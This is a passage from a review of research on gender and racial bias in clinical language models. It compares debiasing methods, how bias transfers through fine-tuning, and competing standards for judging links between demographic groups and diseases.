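Later the same year, Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020) used a more direct method on data from the same hospital in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*. They predicted deaths in hospital and 25 acute conditions by combining two models, one that used the notes and one that used measurements such as blood pressure. The text model used BioWordVec, a set of fixed word embeddings from medical text.

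The team chose sets of words about gender or race and used them to find the directions b₁, b₂ and so on along which the embeddings differ between groups. For each word w, they calculated the part that lies along those directions, subtracted it, and rescaled the result to length 1:

w_B = (w · b₁)b₁ + (w · b₂)b₂ + …

w′ = (w − w_B) ÷ length of (w − w_B)

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, the first of which runs from female to male, and "hypertension" is (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting the part along the gender direction, (0.28, 0), leaves (0, 0.96), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). If "male" and "female" differ only in the first dimension, "hypertension" is now equally close to both.

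Chen and colleagues compared this method with a correction applied to the model's predictions, which Hardt and colleagues proposed when they introduced equalized odds. The correction leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group, with some randomness, so that recall and false alarm rates match across groups as closely as possible.

Debiased embeddings generally narrowed the differences between groups in recall and in the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Correcting the predictions narrowed these differences more but made the predictions less accurate. For one of the 25 conditions, the debiased embeddings reduced the differences between racial groups and improved accuracy compared with the uncorrected model, but Chen and colleagues stress that this did not happen consistently.

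This is the best clinical evidence that lowering intrinsic bias lowers clinical disparities, but some of the groups were very small. The test data for predicting deaths included only 60 Asian patients. About 13% of patients in the training data died, which suggests about eight deaths among those 60, so one more correct prediction would raise recall for the group by around 12 percentage points. The fairness measure was the range between the best-served and worst-served groups, and a small group can easily rank best or worst by chance.

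The method is also hard to apply to current models because they have no fixed list of word embeddings that a developer could edit once and reuse in every sentence.

### How a repair can be lost before it reaches the task

Experiments outside medicine help explain why these improvements were small. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) applied three debiasing methods to seven BERT-type models. One removed gender directions from the models' internal layers. Another trained the models on text with the genders swapped, and the third randomly switched off more of each network during extra training, to make it rely less on any single association. All three generally lowered the models' bias scores on three intrinsic tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

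The team then fine-tuned the debiased models for three tasks. Gender bias fell when the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, which had 5,700 training examples. It rose when the task was to identify people's occupations from their biographies (251,000 examples) or to judge whether one sentence follows from another (nearly 393,000). The debiasing therefore held up best on the task with the least training data.

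Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias after every 500 steps of fine-tuning and found that it rose during training in both the original and the debiased models. They explain that this can happen when the training text itself contains a stereotype or when a neutral text has a biased label. In hospital records, the text might be a note in which a doctor dismisses a woman's chest pain as anxiety, and the biased label might be a missing diagnosis of heart disease in a woman who had it. A model fine-tuned on such records would learn to miss heart disease in women even if it did not associate the disease with men before fine-tuning.

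Relearning doesn't fully explain why disparities persist after debiasing. Some debiased models were more biased than the originals early in fine-tuning, before they had learned much from the task. In *Hurtful Words*, the language model was frozen, so it couldn't relearn anything, yet most of the gaps remained.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested bias transfer more directly. They used several methods to change the intrinsic bias of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, before fine-tuning it on two tasks: identifying which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. In the unmodified model, intrinsic bias correlated with downstream bias at 0.43 across the occupations and at 0.59 across 50 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim".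 Taken alone, both correlations are some evidence for the within-model claim.

But when the team lowered the intrinsic bias, downstream bias barely changed. However strongly they debiased the model, it was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. Even a model with random starting weights, which had no associations to transfer, showed much the same pattern of bias across occupations after fine-tuning. In a regression, the share of women among each occupation's fine-tuning biographies explained almost all of the downstream bias that the intrinsic score had seemed to predict. This suggests that the two biases were correlated because the pretraining and fine-tuning texts both reflected who does which job.

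Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't work well either. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). Removing every mention of a group from the Wikipedia comments helped only when the model had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained model classified the word "gay" as toxic even without context, which it had probably learned from the web. So pre-training matters, but the team's debiasing method didn't undo its effects. For a hospital, the biography result suggests that having equal numbers of men and women with hypertension in the training notes may not be enough if doctors describe the two differently.

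Jin, Barbieri and colleagues provide some contrary evidence in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They reduced bias by fine-tuning a model, then adapted it to new tasks. Steed and colleagues cite the work as showing that reducing bias first can help later on, but Kaneko and colleagues object that it covered one model and two datasets. The method also differs from the others because the developer corrects the model's behaviour on one task and hopes the correction carries over to another. This approach is more promising for medicine than lowering a word association score, but it requires a task and a downstream measure from the start.

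A hospital may also use a model through prompts alone, without fine-tuning, during which the model could relearn a bias. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* suggests that associations carry over more strongly under prompting than after fine-tuning. The effects of debiasing might too, but this finding doesn't show that they will for any particular method.

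### A repair that partly carried over

The strongest support for the claim that lowering intrinsic bias lowers clinical disparities comes from *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, which tested versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "women" and "men". The intrinsic score is the difference between the two probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to 1. For example, rescaled probabilities of 0.78 for "women" and 0.22 for "men" give a score of 0.56.

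Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, but it can overcorrect. Gemma ended up giving all the probability to the answer that went against the stereotype, and its score rose from 0.61 to 1. To bring the two probabilities closer together, the team added a penalty equal to their squared difference. A second penalty kept the model's answers to neutral questions close to the original ones. With both penalties, the scores fell to 0.06 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.03 for Phi, reductions of 85% to 93%.

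The team then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from descriptions of people that included their sex. They did this first with a simple classifier on top of frozen embeddings and then by fine-tuning the model itself. Across both methods, three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, the repaired model was fairer in 47 of 54 comparisons, a far more consistent result than any in the clinical studies.

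However, removing about nine-tenths of the measured association reduced the equalized odds gap, a measure of how much error rates differ between men and women, by only about 6% on average across all the published results. In fine-tuned Llama, the gap on the credit data nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.240. Reporting only the reduction in measured association would therefore greatly overstate the benefit.

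The result still shows that reducing intrinsic bias can have some effect after fine-tuning, which Steed and colleagues' experiments gave little reason to expect. Part of the reason may be that the team fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have preserved more of the reduction than ordinary fine-tuning would. The questions used to reduce bias also matched the tasks well, since both concerned money. A medical version would need questions about the diseases that the model will diagnose. Training on the financial questions also lowered bias on CrowS-Pairs and another general test, but this shows transfer between intrinsic tests, not from finance to diagnosis.

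### Editing sex and race inside a model

Newer methods let researchers find where a model represents a patient's sex or race and change that representation as the model runs. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", then inserted that activity at one layer while the model was inventing a patient with multiple sclerosis. The share of invented patients who were women fell from 94% without the insertion to zero when the researchers made the inserted activity at least twice as strong, with all the patients now men.

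The team also tested clinical questions. They removed the words that showed the patient's sex from 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, then asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. Inserting "female" instead of "male" raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and inserting "Black" instead of "white" raised it by 8.25 points. In one teaching case, changing the patient's stated sex altered the rank of the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places.

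These results show that changing the model's internal representation of a patient's sex or race can change its clinical answer. But the edits changed the patient's sex or race, as a patient swap test does, and did not change the model's associations with depression. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that their methods could lead to ways of reducing bias, but did not test any.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did test one. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They searched two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient. The feature they found was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions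 of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

Strengthening this feature made the models more likely to say that a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written explanations never gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the problem.

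To reduce the bias, the team switched the feature off. They first had the models invent patients with three conditions, an association test like the one Zack and colleagues used. Then they gave the models real summaries of hospital stays, added "African-American" or "white" to each, and asked whether the patient was at risk of the same condition. For this second test, they switched off every feature they had linked to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The table shows the racial gap on the hospital summaries in log-odds, where 0 means race made no difference to the answer.

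| Condition (model size) | Invented patients who were Black, before and after | Racial gap on hospital summaries before | Reduction in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2 billion) | 88%, 46% | 0.15 | None |
| Gestational hypertension (2 billion) | 85%, 52% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids (9 billion) | 99%, 73% | 0.51 | 0.05 |

For fibroids, a gap of 0.51 means that calling the patient African-American multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.67. After the repair, it still multiplied them by about 1.58. Switching off the features made no difference to decisions about pain relief in either model.

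This tests the repair claim directly because it uses the same models and conditions for both the intrinsic and clinical measurements. The results are evidence against the claim, since the association score for cocaine abuse nearly halved while the bias on hospital summaries stayed the same. Ahsan and Wallace think that a model may represent race in one place during a simple task, but spread it across many features and mix it with clinical ideas when it reads a long note. If so, a developer could remove the remaining racial information only by also removing information that the model needs for diagnosis.

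Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024, and a better method might find more of the features involved. Other ways of changing a model after pre-training have also had limited success in changing the associations themselves. For example, alignment methods failed to correct the disease rankings in Cross-Care.

### Repairing the model, the data or the output

A developer who finds a gap between groups of patients can change the language model, the data used to train it for the task, or its output. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* reports results for all three. The data was changed by adding a copy of each training example with the person's sex switched, and the output by prompting the model again to revise its answer. The table averages the published results for the fine-tuned models over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

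| Repair | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 75.4% |
| Model: balanced unlearning | 0.248 | 74.9% |
| Data: copies with the sex switched | 0.243 | 75.5% |
| Output: revised answers | 0.235 | 73.3% |
| Model and data together | 0.233 | 75.3% |

The team concludes that its method generally improves fairness more than the other two. These averages don't support that for equalized odds, but they depend heavily on the credit data, which is the smallest of the three datasets and gave erratic results. Without it, unlearning reduced the gap by about 8% and the switched copies by 6%. Combining the two worked better than either alone, which is a good reason to use an intrinsic repair alongside work on the task, not instead of it.

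Changing the output had the largest effect in the clinical study by Chen and colleagues, as expected, because that method directly targets the error rates they used to judge it. But it has drawbacks in a hospital. The system needs data on each patient's group, and because the thresholds are partly random, two patients in the same group with identical records could get different results. It can also equalize recall by lowering it for one group. In the invented example from the first section, where the model detected 70% of true cases in women and 80% in men, a developer could close the gap by making the model miss another 20 men. Zhang and colleagues question whether it would be ethical to use a model made fairer at one group's expense, and think healthcare providers should decide case by case.

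A simpler option is to change the prompt. Ahsan and Wallace added the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race", which significantly reduced the racial gap in four of their five tests, a much better result than they got from switching off features. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. Prompts are also not dependable in general. The Apple team that reported the high correlations discussed earlier found that popular prompts for reducing bias did not consistently stop bias from carrying over.

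The main advantage of repairing the model is that a developer does it once and every later application could benefit. With the other methods, developers have to make switched copies for each new task, or set thresholds again for each new task and probably each hospital. But any damage from repairing the model also spreads to every application. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods and found that they tended to make models worse at predicting text but had little effect on ordinary language tasks. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) argues that such tests are too lenient because they may contain few of the words that debiasing changes most, such as words for women. Using test data with more of these words, it found that earlier evaluations had consistently underestimated the effects.

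Average performance could hide the same problem in medicine. Across the 57 tasks in *Hurtful Words*, performance before and after gender debiasing had a correlation of 0.996. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a classifier finds true cases without raising false alarms, fell from 38.8% to 26.9% on the task of identifying disorders of the heart's electrical conduction from all of a patient's notes. After debiasing a medical model, developers therefore need to recheck recall for each disease and each group, because a lower association score or a stable average would not reveal such a loss.

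## When a link between group and disease is knowledge, not bias

Developers who debias a model assume that the association they remove is a fault. That is usually reasonable for occupations but often wrong for diseases. Most nurses are women, but a man can do the job just as well, so few people would object to a model that links nursing equally with both sexes. About nine in ten Americans with lupus, an autoimmune disease, are also women, but a doctor who ignored that would be worse at diagnosing it.

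Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that association tests don't settle whether a model should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. In medicine, a model can score well on such a benchmark because it lacks knowledge of real links between group and disease.

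### Two standards for the same score

Researchers judge a model's links between groups and diseases by two standards. The *equal-association standard* requires the model to link a disease equally strongly with every group. The *prevalence standard* requires the strength of each link to match the group's real share of patients with the disease.

CLIMB applies the equal-association standard to every diagnosis that both sexes can have. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual healthcare benchmark, also treats neutrality as the ideal when a model fills gaps in clinical sentences, and it rates medical models as the most biased. A neutrality score can't show whether those models have learned more stereotypes or more medicine. Cross-Care used the prevalence standard, as did *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), which compared disease associations in training text with GPT-4's output and with US prevalence.

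The standards can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of the people with a disease are men and 40% are women, which is almost exactly the US split for hepatitis B. Three invented models give these average probabilities to male and female names:

| Model | Men | Women | AssocMAD | Men's share minus real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 points |
| Even | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −10 points |
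| Backwards | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.2 | −20 points |

For the accurate model, the mean is 0.05 and each sex is 0.01 away from it, so AssocMAD is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The even model gets a perfect 0 although it is wrong. The backwards model is worse, but it also gets 0.2 because AssocMAD ignores direction.

A score of 0.2 is not trivial in CLIMB, where five of the 13 models averaged less than that for sex. The penalty is larger for diseases with a more uneven sex ratio. A model whose associations matched the real sex ratio for lupus would score 0.79 on that disease, while the worst average for any model in CLIMB was 0.53.

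The accurate model's association is also useful. Suppose an uncommon disease occurs at 1.2 times the average rate in men and 0.8 times in women, in a population with equal numbers of each. If a patient has a 50% probability of the disease based on symptoms alone, taking sex into account raises it to about 55% for a man and lowers it to about 44% for a woman.

### Whether the tests detect real differences

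A test of medical associations should at least reflect that only women get ovarian cancer. Zhang and colleagues checked this in CLIMB with 3,116 diagnoses that only women can have and 529 that only men can. They counted a model as correct when it gave a higher average probability to names of the right sex. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Correct on female-only diagnoses | Correct on male-only diagnoses | Average of the two |
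|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 63% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94% | 14% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| Asclepius 7B (medical) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70% | 8% | 39% |

Llama 2 13B preferred female names for most of the women's diseases, but it did the same for most of the men's diseases, so its result on the women's list is weak evidence of medical knowledge. A model that always preferred the same sex would average 50% across the two lists. The 13 models averaged 48%, and only Mistral v0.3 was right more than half the time on both lists.

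Zhang and colleagues note that the differences in probability were usually small, and suggest that the models had trouble recognising these diagnoses as specific to one sex. The test more likely failed to detect knowledge the models had. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven models write patient records, including the 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2. None of the seven made significant errors in patients' sex for prostate cancer or for preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy. If CLIMB's name test can't detect that kind of knowledge, its results for hypertension deserve little weight.

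In *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, Gray and Wu (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration tried to separate expected associations from unexpected ones. They drew up three lists of conditions based on sex ratio. The first has conditions at least 99 times as common in one sex, such as testicular cancer. The second adds conditions at least three times as common in one sex, such as osteoporosis. The third has conditions with a ratio of 1.25 to 1 or less, such as meningitis.

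Their score, SD-WEAT, adapts the WEAT test. They draw four words at random from a pool of gendered words, split them into two pairs and calculate the WEAT effect size. The score is the standard deviation of the effect sizes from 100 such draws. It is high when the choice of gendered words strongly affects which conditions are closest to them. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Ratio of 99:1 or more | Ratio of 3:1 or more | Ratio of 1.25:1 or less |
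|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 |
| BERT | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 |
| LegalBERT | 0.400* | 0.200 | 0.749 |
| BioBERT (medical) | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 |
| GPT-2 | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 |
| BioGPT (medical) | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* |

A well-informed model should have significant scores in the first two columns and not in the last. GloVe and BioBERT fit that pattern. This design is more sensible than CLIMB's because it counts real differences between groups as knowledge, and it detected knowledge that CLIMB's test missed in newer models.

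But the numbers are hard to use. BERT's 0.938 on the balanced conditions is the highest score in the table, yet it isn't significant. The standard deviation also ignores direction, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women could score as well as one that linked it with men. Because WEAT compares one set of conditions with another, a model that linked all ten balanced conditions equally strongly with men would show no bias.

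Gray and Wu leave it to healthcare professionals to decide which associations are desirable. Even for breast cancer, the desirable association is debatable. A strong link with women is accurate, but a developer worried about missed cases in men might prefer a weaker one.

### Models that exaggerate real differences

The study by Huang and colleagues is the largest application of the prevalence standard to patient records written by models. Seven models each wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all. The team subtracted each group's real share of US patients from its share of the records. Depending on the model, the sex ratio differed significantly from that of real US patients for 14 to 18 of the 20 diseases.

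The models mostly got the direction of the link right but its size wrong. The table gives results for Qwen-14B, with an equal-association score calculated from the published shares using the AssocMAD formula.

| Disease | Men among real patients | Men in Qwen-14B's records | Difference | Equal-association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 10.7% | 0.5% | −10.2 points | 0.99 |
| Major depression | 36.7% | 0.6% | −36.1 points | 0.99 |
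| Hypertension | 52.2% | 97.3% | +45.1 points | 0.97 |
| Hepatitis B | 59.8% | 99.0% | +39.2 points | 1.00 |
| HIV | 81.1% | 98.5% | +17.4 points | 1.00 |

Qwen-14B is about equally biased on all five diseases by the equal-association standard, but by the prevalence standard its error for hypertension is more than four times its error for lupus. The prevalence figures would be much more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

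Larger models wrote more complete records and generally had more lopsided sex ratios, although Huang and colleagues say this trend was not statistically significant. In the records written by the smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, 46.8% of hypertension patients were men, which is close to reality. That model also wrote the fewest usable records, so a better-looking association score again went with a less capable model.

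Tsintsiper and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in psychiatry, where models assigned cases to women almost every time. They argue that women's higher rates of depression and anxiety, about 1.5 to 2 times those in men, can't explain this.

A model that knows the true sex ratio could still invent too many patients of the more common sex if it were guessing each patient's sex. When 60% of patients are men, always guessing "male" is right 60% of the time, while guessing "male" for a random 60% of patients is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always naming the more common sex is therefore the best way to guess one patient's sex, but it is a serious fault when a medical school wants 1,000 realistic cases. So a skewed set of invented patients doesn't establish that a model has the wrong ratio, and the prevalence standard suits probabilities better than single guesses.

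### Why prevalence is an unreliable reference

The prevalence standard depends on trustworthy figures, which don't exist for most diseases, including 74 of Cross-Care's 89. Huang and colleagues assembled figures for 20 diseases, but their sources measure different things. The source for lupus counts new cases, the one for endocarditis (an infection of the heart) counts deaths, and the one for sarcoidosis uses health care records. Sources can also disagree. Women are 74% of rheumatoid arthritis patients in Huang and colleagues' data but about 66% in the older study that Ahsan and colleagues cite, so a model that matched one figure would be off by about eight points on the other.

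Underdiagnosis is a deeper problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in a town have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90 of the men but only 60 of the women. The town's records show a 60:40 split. The accurate model from the earlier example matches these records but reproduces the doctors' mistake, while the even model is right. A developer couldn't tell from either model's score whether the split in the records came from a real difference in disease rates or from underdiagnosis.

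Mental illness may be a real case of this. Sogancioglu and colleagues call an association "accurate" if it agrees with the medical evidence and "conflicting" if it doesn't, but they struggle to apply the distinction. They first suggest that linking mental illness with women would be conflicting, because women's higher rate of diagnosis may reflect social bias. Later they count a link between depression and men as conflicting, because women are diagnosed more often. By these two arguments, a model would be wrong whether it linked depression with women or with men. They also note that some men whose records show substance abuse may have underlying depression.

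Race is also a poor proxy for biology. Gray and Wu's lists include Tay-Sachs disease, which is linked to Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, and Salla disease, which is linked to Finnish ancestry. American records would usually class both groups as white, so an association with "white" patients would hide the specific ancestry. Other differences in prevalence between racial groups can be real without being genetic. CLIMB has no list of ethnicity-specific diagnoses because Zhang and colleagues found too little robust evidence to make one without relying on stereotypes.

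Some of what medicine taught about race was false. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked the answers for debunked claims and found some from every model. All four models described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that don't exist. GPT-4 correctly answered in every run that the two groups have the same pain threshold, but one of its answers put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people.

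These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but the kidney questions are still instructive. From 1999, a widely used equation for estimating kidney function included a term for Black patients, on the assumption that they have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this a misconception and says the equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function for decades. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both promoted using race in some runs, even when the question didn't mention race.

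An association score could easily mislead a developer. Suppose a model links kidney disease strongly with Black patients but also uses the old equation. It will overestimate their kidney function and miss cases, while a developer looking at the score would probably worry about too many diagnoses. The harm comes from misinterpreting a blood test, which the association score doesn't measure. A developer can measure that error by asking the model directly how to interpret the test, as Omiye and colleagues did.

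What counts as knowledge also changes. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, kidney and obstetric tools had quickly dropped race by 2021, and American and European lung societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023. Some experts warned that removing a strong predictor could widen disparities. A model trained on decades of medical text has all sides of this debate in its training data, but most of that text predates the changes.

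### How knowledge can hide the effect of stereotypes

If an intrinsic score adds knowledge and stereotype together, it can fail to predict harm even when stereotypes do cause harm. Suppose a model's score is K + S, where K comes from real differences between groups and S from stereotypes, and the two vary independently across models. Suppose also that harm to patients depends on S alone. Then

correlation between score and harm = √[variance of S ÷ (variance of K + variance of S)]

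If knowledge has four times the variance of stereotype, the correlation between benchmark score and harm is √(1/5), or 0.45, even though stereotypes cause all of the harm. Knowledge probably also prevents some errors. If it reduces harm as much as stereotype increases it, and the two vary equally, the correlation is zero. If knowledge varies more than stereotype, the correlation is negative, and models that look more biased tend to be safer.

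This weakens the sceptics' case, because a null result may reflect a badly built score and not harmless associations. The general preference for male or female names discussed earlier better explains CLIMB's negative correlations, though. CLIMB's scores showed almost no knowledge of which diseases are specific to one sex, so they probably contained too little knowledge to hide a bias.

The mixture of knowledge and stereotype matters more for repairing a model. Ahsan and colleagues found that the two can share the same internal representations. They repeated their insertion experiment on OLMo with activity from the word "prostate" instead of "Male", this time while the model completed sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". The insertion removed the female pronoun from 25 of the 26 completions that had originally used one, usually replacing it with "he". The model apparently represents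 maleness in much the same way whether it comes from a medical fact or an explicit word. A developer might still be able to weaken only the link between nurses and women, but erasing sex from the model altogether would also put the medical facts at risk.

Debiasing prompts can do similar damage. Wang and colleagues added four published debiasing instructions to factual questions and found that models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The questions didn't cover medicine, but a clinical model that reacted the same way would be less likely to use a patient's sex when it matters.

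### Testing only diseases with no real difference

Defenders of intrinsic scores can reasonably reply that the test should use only diagnoses that are equally common in both groups. Any association that remains can't be knowledge of a real difference, so the right target is zero.

Huang and colleagues' figures show what such a test might find. Six of their diseases meet Gray and Wu's limit of 1.25 to 1: hypertension, bacterial pneumonia, COVID-19, Huntington disease, multiple myeloma and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. All six larger models over-represented men in every one of these diseases, by 11 to 47 points. The same models made most lupus patients women, so they seem to have treated a patient as male unless the disease was known for affecting women. This is a much clearer sign of bias than a high AssocMAD averaged over tens of thousands of diagnoses, although it has not yet been shown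 to affect diagnosis.

The restriction has drawbacks. Choosing the diseases still requires prevalence data, so underdiagnosis can distort the list. In the invented town, doctors miss the disease in women, so a developer would exclude it even though it is equally common in both sexes. A list for race would also be shorter and more disputed than one for sex.

It would also leave out heart attacks, which are more common in men, even though GPT-4o did worse on them for women in Krieger and colleagues' study. For such diseases, a developer could instead score how far the model's difference exceeds the real one. For GPT-4o's invented heart attack patients, the excess is 93% − 61%, or 32 points. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men, the true excess is larger.

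Wang and colleagues offer another way to keep diseases with real group differences in the test. They use one score for recognizing real differences and another for claiming a difference only when there is one. Suppose a developer asks a model which sex is more prone to each of 200 diseases, 100 with a real difference and 100 without. The model names the right sex for 80 of the first 100 and wrongly claims a difference for 60 of the others. Its *difference awareness* is 80/100, or 0.80. Its *contextual awareness* is 80/(80 + 60), or 0.57. A model that always answers "equal" would get 0 for difference awareness, so it could no longer pass.

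## Which medical test should serve as the yardstick

An intrinsic score can fail to predict a downstream result because the downstream test is poor. CLIMB's swap test and Zack and colleagues' teaching cases both count as downstream, but neither affected any patient's care. Medical tests of bias differ from one another about as much as they differ from intrinsic tests, so a score that predicts one may not predict another. The table ranks the medical tests roughly by how close they are to patient care.

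| Test | What it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with the patient's group swapped | Which of several listed answers the model picks | Decisions with no single right answer |
| Written cases | What the model recommends for an invented patient | How real notes describe different groups |
| Real notes | What the model concludes from actual records | What a clinician does with the output |
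| Open answers judged by clinicians | Whether experts see bias in the model's advice | Whether the advice changes anybody's care |
| Advice seen by a working clinician | What the clinician decides with the model's help | Later effects on the patient's health |

Parts of this order are debatable. For example, tests with open answers usually use invented questions, so in that respect they are further from actual care than tests that use real notes.

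### Exam questions and direct comparisons

Exams are easy to run and have an answer key, but when models score near the maximum, there is little room for a gap in accuracy between groups. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes models' scores on medical licensing exams as near-perfect and the exams as a poor reflection of clinical practice. If a model averages 98% over equal numbers of questions about women and men, its accuracy for the two groups can't differ by more than four percentage points.

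High scores may also not reflect medical understanding. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often guessed correctly without the image a question was about, and changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt.

The choice of task also matters, because a test that scores only diagnoses can miss problems in a model's other judgments. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 117 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with five possible diagnoses. It kept the patient's sex the same and assigned each model a female, male or unspecified gender role. In every model, more than 90% of diagnoses were consistent across the three roles. But when the models judged whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, Llama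 3.1 8B was consistent in only 59% of cases.

The figure for diagnoses can also overstate consistency. The study counted a case as consistent if all three answers were right or all three were wrong, so a model could switch from one wrong diagnosis to another and still count as consistent. Gemma 2 2B was over 95% consistent by this measure but right less than half the time.

Some tests have medical content but barely resemble real medical use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, told seven models about two healthy ten-year-olds who differed only in one trait, such as race or family income, and asked which was more likely to develop obesity. The models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. A parent or doctor normally asks about one child, so this is close to an association test. Childhood obesity is also linked to family income, so choosing the low-income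 child may reflect knowledge rather than bias, as discussed in the previous section.

### Written cases

The best-known test of this kind comes from the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). It uses 500 emergency cases written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each case has one version without social details and 23 versions that each add a label such as Black, unhoused, high-income or transgender. Nine other models answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

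| Question | Models with significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Gemma 2 9B scored unhoused patients 3.0% higher |
| How much further testing? | 4 of 9 | Qwen 2 72B scored high-income patients 7.4% higher |
| Send home, observe or admit? | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5 mini scored unhoused patients 13.6% higher |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to say yes for unhoused patients |

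If urgency is the yardstick, there is almost no bias for an intrinsic score to predict. The few significant results could be due to chance, since 23 groups and nine models make 207 comparisons. But every model showed bias in the mental health assessments.

Some of this bias may not be harmful. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so some of the extra assessments might help them. Others would waste time or insult a patient who came in with a broken wrist. The test measures how far a label shifts the answer from the one given without it, and every shift counts as a fault.

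The version published in *Nature Medicine* was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 versions of each and more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, its main differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same group later tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and reported no improvement over GPT-4o in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025).

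*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine newer models, suggests that this kind of test may measure bias in the wrong place. The team wrote cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then varied both the patient's details and the tone of the notes. A neutral note might state that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatizing version describes him as "insisting" that he does. The models chose among four treatment plans, which the team scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive.

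Stigmatizing language lowered the treatment scores of all nine models, and a single sentence of it was enough to make a significant difference. It had a far larger effect than changing the patient's name, age, gender or race. The team describes current models as relatively robust to such changes, which seems to conflict with the GPT-5 result. This might be because the stigma study didn't vary housing or transgender identity, which had some of the largest effects in the emergency cases, and didn't ask about mental health assessments.

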